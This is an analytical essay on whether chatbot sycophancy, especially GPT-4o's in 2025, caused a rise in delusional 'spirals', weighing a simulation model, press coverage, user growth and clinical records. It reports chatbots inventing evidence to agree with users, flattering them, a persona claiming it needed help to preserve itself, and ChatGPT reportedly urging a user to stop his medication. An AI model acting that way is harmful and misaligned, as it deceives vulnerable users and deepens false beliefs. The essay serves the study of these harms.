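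Suppose she wonders whether she has made a mathematical discovery. She has not, but she starts out 50% confident that she has. In each round she tells the chatbot what she thinks, choosing at random in proportion to her belief, so at 70% she says "I have" seven times out of ten. The chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. Honest evidence points to the truth 60% of the time. But with some probability *s*, the chatbot instead gives her evidence for the opinion she just expressed, making it up if necessary. She doesn't know this and treats every reply as honest.

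If she says "I have" and the chatbot agrees, her belief in the discovery becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

A second agreeable reply takes her to 69% and a third to 77%. Each reply in favour of the discovery multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each reply against it divides them by 1.5. She passes 99%, Chandra and colleagues' threshold for a catastrophic spiral, when she has received twelve more replies in favour than against.

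With an honest chatbot this almost never happens. Only 40% of its evidence points the wrong way, and the chance that the misleading replies ever get twelve ahead is (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. Sycophancy changes the odds because the replies now depend on what she already believes. If *q* is her current belief in the discovery, the chance that the next reply supports it is

*s* × *q* + (1 − *s*) × 0.4.

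This is more than one half whenever *q* is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/*s*. For a chatbot that is sycophantic half the time, the tipping point is 60%. One misleading reply takes her to that point and a second takes her past it. After that, the conversation is more likely to strengthen the false belief than weaken it, although she can still recover by chance. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) extends this approach with a model in which the user's opinion can switch between two stable states, one of which is delusional.

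Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, *s*. Catastrophic spirals became more common as *s* rose, with a statistically clear increase already at *s* = 0.1. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became almost certain of the falsehood. The other half became almost certain of the truth, because the chatbot agreed with that just as readily. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused some spirals, but fewer, and the difference between the two chatbots isolates the effect of agreement.

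Two remedies reduced the number of spirals in the simulation but did not eliminate them. The first was to stop the chatbot from saying anything false, but it could still choose which facts to mention. It had two to choose from in each round, and although each favoured the discovery only 40% of the time, at least one did so 64% of the time. The second was to warn users that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Warned users were most at risk from a moderately sycophantic chatbot, because they soon noticed a very sycophantic one and stopped trusting it. If real users behaved like this, the blatant flattery of the 25 April update could have done less harm per conversation than the subtler flattery that preceded it. But someone already in a spiral may take even blatant flattery as deserved recognition.

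The model depends on the assumptions that the user starts undecided, hears from nobody else and counts each reply as new, independent evidence. Few people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that they live in a simulation. A user who started at 1% would need 23 more replies for the idea than against it, and she would rarely mention it for the chatbot to agree with. Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer but leaves the overall pattern unchanged. The model therefore describes how someone already tempted by an idea becomes convinced of it. It leaves out lost sleep, drugs, mania and a family history of psychosis, and the false confidence it describes is not necessarily a sign of illness.

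The model also isn't specific to GPT-4o. Chandra and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that several leading AI models were sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time. The tipping point at those rates is between 54% and 60%, so on these assumptions any of those AI models could have started a spiral.

We still don't know how often such replies make real people ill. Kimi K2, the fictional Lee and the man in the 30-day script cannot develop psychosis, stop sleeping or leave the chat to talk to a friend. *DelusionEval* uses messages from real people, but those people were answering the original chatbot and could not react to the new replies. A model that reinforces delusions three times as much in a test may not cause three times as many cases. The ratio could be lower if most users ignore such replies, or higher if a small increase in agreement is enough to make many more people ill.

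## Was the rise a wave of reporting?

Almost everything we know about the people affected comes from someone who chose to tell a reporter, a support group, a lawyer or a regulator. In July 2025 John David Pressman, who often writes about the psychology of language models, argued that the stories then appearing had "all the hallmarks of a moral panic". If he was right, then in the formula for known cases, *N* × *r* × *p*, the share of spirals that someone reports (*p*) had jumped while the risk per user (*r*) stayed much the same.

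### The case for a moral panic

Pressman (2025), in *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, put ChatGPT's audience at 122 million people a day. Among that many, some will have a first psychotic episode soon after they start using it, whatever it tells them. He also argues that journalists like to write such stories because readers like to be frightened by technology, and that the stories are useful to campaigners who want to pause AI development and to therapists who fear losing clients to a cheap and sympathetic chatbot. He passes on a suggestion from a Bluesky user, Tommaso Sciortino, that people in a mental health crisis now fixate on language models where they would once have fixated on religious texts. If so, the subject of the delusions may have changed while their number stayed the same.

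Pressman did not think this explained everything. He considered ChatGPT far too sycophantic and blamed training models on human approval. When he asked GPT-4o about the notation in technical papers, it told him he was thinking "at a really sophisticated level". People frightened by a chatbot often wrote to him for reassurance, and he says the chatbot was always ChatGPT. This counts against the idea that the press created the problem, although ChatGPT was also the chatbot most people used.

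A commenter on a roundup of these stories in Transformer claims that mental health visits to American emergency departments stayed flat. We would expect that if people already heading for a breakdown had it while talking to an AI, and "credulous reporters" made these cases look like a rise. But a few hundred extra cases would not show up in a national total, so there could still have been a real rise.

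Some research on the coverage supports the sceptics. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for articles about specific people whose mental health had collapsed after they used a chatbot. The 71 articles they found described only 36 cases. The researchers judged 29 of the headlines alarmist and classed another eight as "moral panic". Only four articles mentioned an alternative explanation. Of the 45 articles with data on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, so the press was largely reporting on litigation. Most of the articles with a recorded outcome were about suicides, so the study is limited as evidence about delusions.

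The study also can't show when the coverage began. The search went back to November 2022, but all 71 articles were published between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026. The sample therefore misses the May and June 2025 articles that made the subject famous, probably because the researchers read only the first 100 results for each query and Google News favours recent stories.

According to *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, it is often unclear in reported cases whether the person had a new illness, an old one that had got worse, or a strange belief that fell short of a delusion. No reported case has established that a chatbot caused the delusion, according to the review. These are good reasons to doubt individual stories, but they don't show whether the number of cases rose, because newspapers can exaggerate a problem that really is growing.

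### How the cases came to light

Most of the dates below come from a timeline in Pressman's essay. The dates of the two New York Times articles come from links in a later Futurism piece, *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026).

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
| 13 March 2025 | Tyler Alterman's story on Twitter (now X) about a relative and a chatbot called Nova |
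| End of March 2025 | Etienne Brisson starts the Human Line Project |
| 29 April 2025 | A Reddit thread with the title "Chatgpt induced psychosis" |
| 4 May 2025 | Rolling Stone on people losing relatives to "spiritual fantasies" |
| 10 and 28 June 2025 | Futurism on delusions, then on people whose delusions had led to jail or hospital |
| 13 June 2025 | The New York Times on chatbots and conspiracy beliefs |
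| 17 July 2025 | Geoff Lewis, an investor in OpenAI, posts strange ChatGPT screenshots |
| 26 August 2025 | The New York Times on ChatGPT and suicide |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven lawsuits against OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Eight US states sue OpenAI |

The story appeared on social media almost two months before the press reported it. Alterman posted that ChatGPT, calling itself Nova, had convinced a relative he called "Bob" that it needed his help to preserve itself. About 1,500 people had shared the post when Pressman counted. Bob's case must have begun before 13 March, and so before the 27 March update. The post also showed a large audience what an "awakened" chatbot was like, less than three weeks before the surge in such personas that Lopez noticed on Reddit. Publicity may therefore have helped cause the surge as well as reveal it.

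A forum post's timestamp shows when it was written, and a relative may write weeks after the trouble began. Forum posts also can't show how many people had the same experience but didn't report it. The Reddit thread of 29 April appeared on the same day that OpenAI published its first explanation of the sycophantic update. Many users were already complaining about flattery, and the thread gave them a name for a more serious problem and a place to describe it, so we can't treat the posts that followed as independent reports.

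A newspaper article appears later still, because the reporter has to find the people and check their stories. The New York Times published the story of Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to believe he was living in a simulation, on 13 June, about a month after he became convinced. News coverage then led to more coverage, and by 23 July *Tech Industry Figures Suddenly Very Concerned* (Wilkins, 2025) was reporting on the industry's alarm over Lewis's posts.

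One measure of the growth in attention is how often people viewed an August 2023 editorial by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard. It warned that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, at a time when there were no verified cases. *ChatGPT psychosis* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the editorial's monthly views rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. June was the last full month Østergaard could have counted, because he submitted his follow-up editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (Østergaard, 2025), on 24 July.

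Dolan notes that the increase coincided with both the news coverage and the sycophantic update. The coverage fits the timing better, since OpenAI had withdrawn the update before May. A thirteenfold increase is also far larger than any plausible growth in ChatGPT's audience over those weeks. If people's readiness to report a spiral had grown by a quarter as much, known cases would have more than tripled without any change in the risk. Doctors saw the same coverage, so their notes may also reflect a greater readiness to report.

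But page views don't measure how many cases were reported, and some readers may have been relatives trying to understand what was happening at home. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard had been hearing from chatbot users, and especially their relatives, since 2023. Monthly counts of those messages would be more useful here than page views, but he has not published them. He is "quite certain" that chatbots play a causal role, though he calls his opinion uninteresting until someone has tested it.

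### Complaints and lawsuits

*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission had received seven complaints in which people said a chatbot had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia. In the one from March 2025, a mother wrote that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication and to stop listening to his parents. *This Was Trauma by Simulation* describes Gizmodo's own records request, which found 93 complaints about ChatGPT from the past year. Some described mental health problems, while others were about hard-to-cancel subscriptions, fake ChatGPT sites, or bad advice on feeding a puppy.

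These complaints are a better record than most because nobody can change their dates afterwards to fit a theory. But each date shows only that the trouble had started by then. Few families in a crisis think of complaining to a consumer regulator, and seven complaints are too few to show a trend.

Lawsuits come long after the onset of delusions, as Brooks's did. The states' suit is an extreme example, since it came about a year and a half after the spring of 2025. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that it followed an $18 billion settlement with Meta over children's safety. A graph of legal actions by date would show a second wave in the autumn of 2026 even if no one else had fallen ill.

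The events described in a complaint can be more useful than its filing date. According to the amended complaint that the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) filed for Jacob Irwin, he had paid for ChatGPT since March 2024 and went through a difficult breakup that December. Yet from January to March 2025 he sent only 10 to 20 messages a day, all about work. If that is right, his spiral began in April at the earliest. Everyone involved knew the dates of OpenAI's updates when his lawyers wrote this, but his chat log could confirm or refute it.

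### The Human Line Project's totals

In March 2025 a relative of Brisson's emailed his family to say he had used ChatGPT to build a sentient AI capable of love. He stopped eating and sleeping, and the police took him to a psychiatric hospital. Patriquin (2025), in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*, reports that Brisson launched the project at the end of that month, while the man was still in hospital. CBS News gives April as the founding date, and Futurism has said summer. The relative's delusion therefore began before chat-history memory launched, and almost certainly before the 27 March update, since he had been talking to the chatbot for weeks before he went into hospital.

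To find out whether this had happened to anyone else, Brisson sent questionnaires to more than 100 people who had written publicly about AI delusions, mostly on Reddit. Ten replied in the first week, and six of them described a hospital stay or a death. Staff and volunteers have kept searching forums and sending questionnaires since then. The table lists the later totals, including one quoted by Chandra and colleagues and one from Dupré's *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*.

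| Date | Cases | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 November 2025 | More than 240 since the start of April | Patriquin |
| Late 2025 | Almost 300 | Chandra and colleagues |
| 20 March 2026 | 350 | Dupré |

Judging by the first and last rows, the project added about one case a day from April to late November 2025 and continued at about that rate until March 2026. The totals show no wave, even though GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August. But the project adds a case when it hears about it, so the totals don't show whether spirals kept beginning at a steady rate. A backlog from the spring could have kept the numbers up all winter.

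The number of cases found also depends on how many people are looking. Brisson started more or less alone, and by November the project had about 15 employees and volunteers. People searching Reddit are also more likely to find a post from last month than one from 2023. Press coverage brings in more cases. The Pulitzer Center describes Jim, who had a severe delusional episode while talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A few months after he recovered, he bought a new phone, and he learned of Brisson's group only because the phone's built-in news feature showed him an article about it.

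The project hears about severe cases more than mild ones. Someone who believed for two weeks that they had made a mathematical breakthrough, and then felt embarrassed, has little reason to report it. Irish Tech News quotes figures that The Guardian published on 26 March 2026: 90 hospitalisations, 15 suicides and six arrests, in stories from 22 countries. Dupré reported 350 cases the same week, so roughly one in four had led to a hospital stay.

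People sometimes confuse the support group's membership with the case count. Daily Sabah reports 300 members, most of whom had used ChatGPT, while The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports about 400, of whom around 20 attend each weekly meeting. After defenders of AI disrupted its early meetings, the group began vetting people who wanted to join.

None of these totals can be used to calculate incidence. The project's questionnaires give an onset date for some cases, but nobody knows what share of spirals the project hears about.

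The channels also overlap. Brooks wrote about his experience on Reddit, and Brisson sent him a questionnaire. The project then referred him to the lawyers who sued OpenAI, and it later hired him. He could appear in counts of forum posts, submissions and lawsuits, which would then seem to confirm each other.

### Memories that fit the calendar

People who learn the date of an update may misremember their own problems as starting closer to it. For example, someone who remembers only that things went wrong in spring might read that ChatGPT's memory changed on 10 April and later recall that their problems started around then.

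A little of this could create a cluster where none existed. Suppose that one spiral began each day from March through May 2025, 92 in all, and that one person in ten later moved the date to 10 April. That day would then appear to have about ten onsets, while every other day had about 0.9. A graph of these dates would make the memory feature look responsible.

The risk is greatest among people who have compared their stories, such as the two husbands and the members of the support group. It is lower for Brooks, because no update was released on 6 May. Counting cases by month reduces the risk somewhat, since a person who moves an onset from 3 April to 10 April is still counted in April. But moving an onset from mid-March to mid-April makes a case that began before the updates seem to follow them.

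### Prompts that pass from user to user

Copying is a different kind of distortion because it creates real cases. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes how users and their personas worked together to write and test awakening prompts, called "seeds", and then posted them online. They also made what Lopez calls "spores", longer files that describe a particular persona so that it can return in a new chat or another company's chatbot. Guides explained the method to people with no technical knowledge.

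Copying alone could produce the timing that Lopez saw. If seeds led to five awakenings in the first two weeks of January 2025 and the number of new awakenings doubled every two weeks, there would be 320 between 26 March and 8 April, slightly more than in the previous twelve weeks combined (315). An observer would see few cases for most of three months and then a sharp rise around the start of April, even if the 27 March update had no effect.

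This would count as a rise in *r*, since more people did begin spirals, but the cause would be other users. Lopez has some evidence that copying was not the main cause. Some users were upset to find the insights they had reached with their AI in other people's posts, and thought that someone had leaked or stolen them. They had apparently arrived at the same themes without reading each other, which suggests that the model was the common source. The two causes could also work together, because a seed spreads faster if a new version of the model responds to it more readily. Chat logs could help to separate them, since a conversation that opens with a copied seed looks different from one that drifts into mysticism after an everyday question.

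### What was written before the coverage?

A record made before the first press report can't be a product of the press. If we take Rolling Stone's article of 4 May 2025 as the start of coverage of ChatGPT delusions, four earlier records of individual cases are publicly known:

- Alterman's post about Bob, from 13 March.
- The mother's complaint to the Federal Trade Commission, from March.
- The email from Brisson's relative, also from March. Patriquin saw screenshots of the man's later chats from hospital, in which the chatbot told him "I will never leave you".
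- The Reddit thread of 29 April.

There are certainly more early cases, but nobody has published a count. OpenAI's executives received their wave of puzzling emails in March. Some of the posts that led Brisson to his first 100 or so contacts must also be early, though one of those contacts was Brooks, whose delusion began only in May. Moore and colleagues analysed 19 chat logs with time stamps that press coverage could not have affected, but the dates have not been published. Lopez went through hundreds of accounts but did not list when each post appeared.

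Four records are enough to reject the idea that journalists invented the phenomenon. They don't support blaming the updates, because three of the four date from March, and at least two of those cases had almost certainly begun before the 27 March update. They also can't show that spirals were becoming more common, because several hundred million users would probably produce four such records in any spring.

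Publicity is a weaker explanation for the shortage of cases from before April 2025. Journalists were covering harmful chatbots well before then. In October 2023 the BBC, Wired and The Register all reported on a man whose chatbot had encouraged him to try to kill the Queen, and a year later the lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide made national news. Neither story prompted large numbers of families to report that ChatGPT had drawn a relative into delusions. If the 2025 coverage had only uncovered a steady flow of cases, it should have uncovered old ones as well. A family whose son broke down in the autumn of 2024 could have recognised him in the New York Times article as easily as a family whose son broke down in May 2025. Yet most of the dated accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed begin between April and September 2025. Some shortage of earlier cases is expected, because ChatGPT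 had fewer users in 2024 and people report recent troubles more readily than old ones. But publicity could explain the whole rise only if those two effects accounted for nearly all of the shortage.

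## Was the rise due to growth in ChatGPT use?

ChatGPT's audience was growing fast in spring 2025, and that growth affects how many cases occur, while press coverage affects how many become known. In *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, published that June, Masley (2025) argued that audience growth was enough to explain the rise. If a company doubles its users in a few months, he reasoned, it will also have twice as many users who are prone to delusions, so any community of people who think its chatbot is a god should double too. He estimated, very roughly, that one person in 444 worldwide has schizophrenia or bipolar disorder and is prone to religious delusions, which would be about 2.25 million of the billion people using chatbots every week. He found it unsurprising that perhaps 10,000 people had come to believe a chatbot was God.

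The argument has to explain both the number of cases and their timing. It does much better on the number.

### How fast did the audience grow?

OpenAI counts how many people use ChatGPT each week. Most of the figures below come from its announcements and interviews, as reported in *Sam Altman says ‘10% of the world now uses our systems’* (Nolan, 2025), *About Chatbot Psychosis* (Raicu) and *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (eWeek, 2026). The latest figure is from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Two others come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by economists who had access to the company's usage data.

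| Date | Weekly users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of November 2024 | Almost 350 million, signed-in users only | Chatterji and colleagues |
| December 2024 | 300 million | Nolan |
| February 2025 | More than 400 million | Nolan |
| Late April 2025 | 500 million | OpenAI |
| End of July 2025 | More than 700 million | Chatterji and colleagues |
| October 2025 | 800 million | Raicu |
| February 2026 | About 900 million | eWeek |
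| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI |

Some of the apparent doubling since November comes from a change in what OpenAI counted. The July figure includes people who had not signed in, whom OpenAI counts by browser cookie, so one person with a phone and a laptop can count twice.

In April 2025, Altman suggested much faster growth. He told a TED interviewer that "something like 10% of the world uses our systems a lot", which would be about 800 million people. The interviewer replied that Altman had told him backstage that use had doubled within weeks. But OpenAI reported 500 million users at the end of that month and did not reach 800 million until the autumn. Altman may have meant a different measure. Masley also thought that weekly users had doubled around April and May, but the published figures grew by only about a quarter between February and late April.

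### How many users would have fallen ill anyway?

Masley's 2.25 million are people who already have a serious mental illness, and few of the known cases fit that description. Of the 95 people who told the Human Line Project about their own experience, Morrin and colleagues found only eight who mentioned a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder. The better comparison is with people who become psychotic for the first time. A large meta-analysis in one of the Lancet journals put the incidence of psychotic disorders at 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users fell ill at that rate in late April 2025, the number each week would have been

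500,000,000 × (26.6 / 100,000) ÷ 52 ≈ 2,600.

The meta-analysis's margin of error puts that figure between 2,100 and 3,000. These people would have fallen ill even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health. About 84,000 of them would have fallen ill from April to September 2025, and the Human Line Project had collected 350 cases by March 2026. All 350 could be coincidental if one in 240 of the newly ill had talked to ChatGPT about their delusions and then come to the project's attention.

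So the number of known cases is not evidence that ChatGPT harmed anyone. But coincidence would also have produced cases the winter before. ChatGPT had 350 million users at the end of November 2024, and the same calculation gives about 1,800 new illnesses a week among them, or 70% of the April figure. If coincidence were the whole explanation, known cases should have been nearly as common that winter as in the spring, unless people were much less likely to report them then.

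### How large a rise can growth explain?

The Human Line accounts allow a rough test. Drawing straight lines between the figures in the table gives an average of about 370 million weekly users from October 2024 to March 2025, and about 630 million from April to September. (For November I used neither the lower press figure nor an average of the two, but the one from the usage study.)

That is 1.7 times as many. If the risk per user and the share of cases reported had stayed the same, onsets should have risen by the same factor, with 63% of the year's cases starting in the second half.

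Morrin and colleagues describe the 86 dated onsets as "largely concentrated" in the second and third quarters of 2025. If all the others fell in the half-year just before, which is the assumption most favorable to the growth explanation, we would expect user growth to put 54 of the 86 in those two quarters. Chance might raise that to about 60, but it would produce 64 or more less than one time in forty. So if at least 64 of the onsets (74%) fell in those two quarters, growth in users cannot be the whole explanation. Publicity could still be the whole explanation, since the survey opened in August 2025 and people remember recent trouble best.

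The true threshold is probably lower, because ChatGPT use grew fastest in places that few of the accounts came from. Raicu quotes an OpenAI statement that by May 2025 adoption was growing over four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Yet 127 of the 185 Human Line accounts came from North America, three from Asia and one from Africa. The project is based in Montreal and may not have reached people elsewhere. Even so, the relevant growth for these accounts is mostly in North America, where it was probably slower than worldwide.

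### The rush for the image generator

One burst of growth in ChatGPT use came so close to the 27 March update that their effects are hard to separate. OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in the same week, and pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli went viral. On 31 March, Altman wrote that ChatGPT had "added one million users in the last hour", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT gained one million new users in an hour today* (2025). After its launch in 2022, ChatGPT took five days to gain its first million users. The surge in "awakened" personas that Lopez saw on Reddit began at almost exactly the same time as the 2025 growth.

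But the hourly figure was a peak, and other measures rose much less. TechSpot (2025) cites an estimate of 46 million app downloads in March, about 10 million (28%) more than in February. Movieguide repeats a Business Insider report that active users rose 5% in the week of 24 March, just before the peak. The Decoder reports that more than 130 million people tried the generator in its first week. Many of them must already have been using ChatGPT, because its weekly users increased by only about 100 million between February and late April.

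If new users had the same risk as existing users, adding 100 million to 400 million should produce 25% more cases. For cases to triple, the new users would have needed eight times the risk of existing users, and many would have had to begin a delusional spiral within days of generating their first image.

The Human Line accounts suggest that newcomers were in the minority. Among the 64 accounts that included how long the person had used a chatbot, the median was 12 months. The survey closed on 2 February 2026, so at least half of those people had started by early February 2025, well before the image generator. Brooks and Irwin were also long-time users. The generator could still have mattered if it brought existing users back to ChatGPT more often and some of them stayed to talk.

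Knowing which plan people had would also help. Newcomers who signed up to make images would mostly have had free accounts, so an early April surge in cases among people who had been paying for months would be evidence against the image generator as the cause.

### Did people use ChatGPT differently?

The number of users understates the growth in use, because the average user was also sending more messages. Chatterji and colleagues found that daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2,627 million in June 2025. Messages unrelated to work rose eightfold, from 238 million to 1,911 million. The researchers also used software to sort a sample of messages by purpose. The share they call "expressing", which asks for neither information nor a task, grew from just under 8% to 13.8%, so the number of these messages rose about tenfold. The category includes feelings and opinions, but presumably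 also "thanks".

If the risk of a spiral depends on how much people talk to ChatGPT, growth in use could explain a much larger rise in cases. The table gives the results of repeating the test on the 86 Human Line accounts for each measure. The result for messages is calculated as if growth was steady over the year.

| Measure of use | Growth from one half-year to the next | Onsets in April–September 2025 needed to rule out growth alone |
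|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.7 times | 64 of 86 |
| All messages | 2.4 times | 70 of 86 |
| Messages unrelated to work | 2.8 times | 72 of 86 |
| "Expressing" messages | 3.2 times | 74 of 86 |

On the last measure, growth in use could explain a tripling of cases without any increase in the risk per message. This is the best version of the growth argument, and user numbers alone aren't enough to refute it.

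GPT-4o's manner may have caused some of the growth in use by drawing people into longer and more personal conversations, so growth and the model's behavior are not clearly rival explanations. OpenAI's test of the April update suggested that people may use a chatbot more when it flatters them. Chatterji and colleagues found that the shift toward non-work use came mainly from existing users changing their habits. Daily messages per user also grew among people who had signed up earlier, which the researchers attribute to better models and to people gradually finding new uses.

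Relationships and personal reflection still made up only 1.9% of messages, and games and role play 0.4%. At June 2025 volumes, 1.9% would be about 50 million messages a day. These categories would miss many delusional spirals. For example, Brooks's conversations about his theory would probably have counted as mathematics. The sample also left out deleted conversations, and people who are ashamed of an episode may well delete theirs.

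Surveys suggest that emotional use of chatbots rose, but they don't show whether it rose in the spring. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a study from early 2024 in which 5% of 428 American students had sought mental health support from a chatbot. In two later samples of about 1,800 American adults each, the figures were 24% and 35%. Different people answered different questions, so the increase may be smaller than it looks. Moore and colleagues cite a figure of 16% for American adults who use chatbots for companionship. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of young respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody. Relatives who describe when the trouble began may therefore be giving the date they found out.

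### How common are such cases?

OpenAI published its first estimate on 27 October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people. *An Echo Chamber of One* notes that the figure doesn't separate psychosis in general from delusions associated with AI.

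OpenAI's percentage also doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually ill. According to Masley's sources, 64 million people have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is 0.8% of the world's population, more than ten times OpenAI's percentage. But most people with these conditions are not in crisis in any given week, so the comparison doesn't rule out harm from ChatGPT.

OpenAI also warns that its system produces false alarms, which matter a lot when the signs it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose that 0.02% of users really showed such signs and the system found them all, but it also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the rest. It would then flag 0.07% of users, most of them wrongly.

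OpenAI's October figure can't show whether the rate had changed since the spring, because OpenAI published no equivalent for that period. The figure came out after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and OpenAI cautioned that later figures might not be comparable. Raicu quotes Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, warning that AI companies tend to publish findings that reflect well on them.

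An independent estimate comes from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* describes how he surveyed 4,156 readers of his blog in 2025 without telling them the subject in advance. He asked whether they or anyone close to them, meaning family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends, had shown signs of AI psychosis. They reported 77 cases. Assuming that each reader had about 150 such people in mind, he calculated

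77 / (4,156 × 150) ≈ 1 / 8,100,

which he rounded to one in 10,000 a year, since chatbots had been popular for only about a year. To check the method, he also asked how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael, and the answers came close to the known rates.

Alexander could classify 60 of the cases from readers' descriptions. In 19, the person already had a psychotic illness, and in another 19 there were other risk factors, such as drug use. Sixteen people had only picked up odd ideas. The other six had become psychotic with no known risk factor, so he estimated the incidence of AI psychosis in this strict sense at one in 100,000 a year. That is about 4% of the ordinary incidence of psychotic disorders, low enough that most psychiatrists would never notice it. His readers may have been less reliable about AI psychosis than about twins, because the label was new,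 vague and widely reported. The essay gives no onset dates, so it can't show whether the rate changed in the spring.

A study of conversations with another chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, provides some evidence of a rising rate. According to Futurism, fewer than one in 1,000 of the conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The share with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, a broader category, rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Growth in users alone would not raise this share. GPT-4o can't have caused the increase directly, so people may have been changing how they used chatbots in general.

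### Use kept growing after the summer

Every user figure OpenAI has published for ChatGPT since the summer of 2025 has been higher than the one before. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, almost twice its average for April to September 2025. If growth in use alone explained the rise in cases, the number of new cases should have risen in proportion, to about 35% above its April to September 2025 average by the winter of 2025–26 and about 90% above it by September 2026.

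The Human Line accounts don't show the first part of that rise. If growth in use explained the cases, more should have begun in the last quarter of 2025 than in either of the two quarters before it, but most of the dated cases began in those two earlier quarters. Reporting delays explain some of the shortfall, although a person whose trouble began in October had up to four months to fill in the form. Safer models could also have offset the growth in users, but in that case the number of cases depended on the model as well as on use. A clear fall in new cases after August 2025 would be very hard to explain by growth alone, because the number of people at risk was still rising.

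## Do hospital records show the same rise?

Two research teams, one in Denmark and one in Tennessee, have searched the clinical notes of about 270,000 patients in total for mentions of chatbots. Doctors and nurses keep these notes whether or not the family has read about AI psychosis or contacted a journalist, support group or lawyer. But a chatbot appears in the notes only if the patient brings it up or a doctor asks, and someone then writes it down. Clinicians' habits therefore affect what share of cases gets recorded, and so how many the searches can find.

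### Denmark, up to June 2025

*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, by Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard, draws on psychiatric records from the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million people. Between 1 September 2022 and 12 June 2025, staff wrote 10.7 million notes on the 53,974 patients who had contact with the region's psychiatric services. The researchers searched these notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT suggested, and found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of them then independently read the 181 notes for signs that a chatbot might have contributed to the patient's symptoms.

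The researchers settled on 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. Fewer than five had mania or a related state. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

Notes containing one of the search terms became more common over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says part of the increase is probably due to greater awareness among the staff who write the notes. Petrova (2026) points out in *AI and mental health* that doctors in the region did not routinely ask patients about chatbots. If they had asked one patient in 50 in 2023 and one in ten in 2025, they would have recorded about five times as many cases even if the patients had not changed. Østergaard works at the region's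 university hospital and had been warning about chatbots since 2023, so his colleagues may have been quicker to ask than doctors elsewhere.

The search ended 11 weeks after the 27 March 2025 update and five weeks after chat-history memory reached Danish subscribers, which was too early to test the effect of either change. Those 11 weeks make up about 8% of the time between ChatGPT's launch and the end of the search. At a constant rate, we would expect 0.9 of the 11 delusion cases to fall in them. If the update had immediately tripled the rate, we would expect 2.4, and the difference between 0.9 and 2.4 cases is too small to tell from chance.

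Even this assumes that people see a doctor as soon as their delusions begin. The Danish student who uploaded his diary to ChatGPT entered hospital about three months later. Someone whose delusions began on the day of the March update and who took as long to reach a hospital would have arrived two weeks after the search ended.

Because the study ends early, most of its 11 delusion cases probably came before the update and before Rolling Stone's article of 4 May. For even half of them to date from after 27 March, the daily rate would have had to rise about elevenfold. The Danish records therefore probably add several cases, which clinicians wrote down at the time, to the four publicly known from before the article. Psychiatrists were already seeing delusions that involved chatbots when OpenAI made its changes, though perhaps less often than they did later.

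### Vanderbilt, up to April 2026

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville searched their records after noticing more patients with delusions about AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Their study covers 215,712 people who received mental health care there between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026, including the months that the Danish search missed. The clinicians already suspected a rise when they searched, and other hospitals may not have had one.

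In *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые*, an article for the Russian science magazine N + 1, Лищук (2026) reports that the team searched records of more than 578,000 visits for words connected with AI and kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, which left 187 visits by 73 people. According to the team's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, three raters then read the notes and sorted the patients into groups.

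| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis: chatbot use made the symptoms worse | 28 | 17 (61%) |
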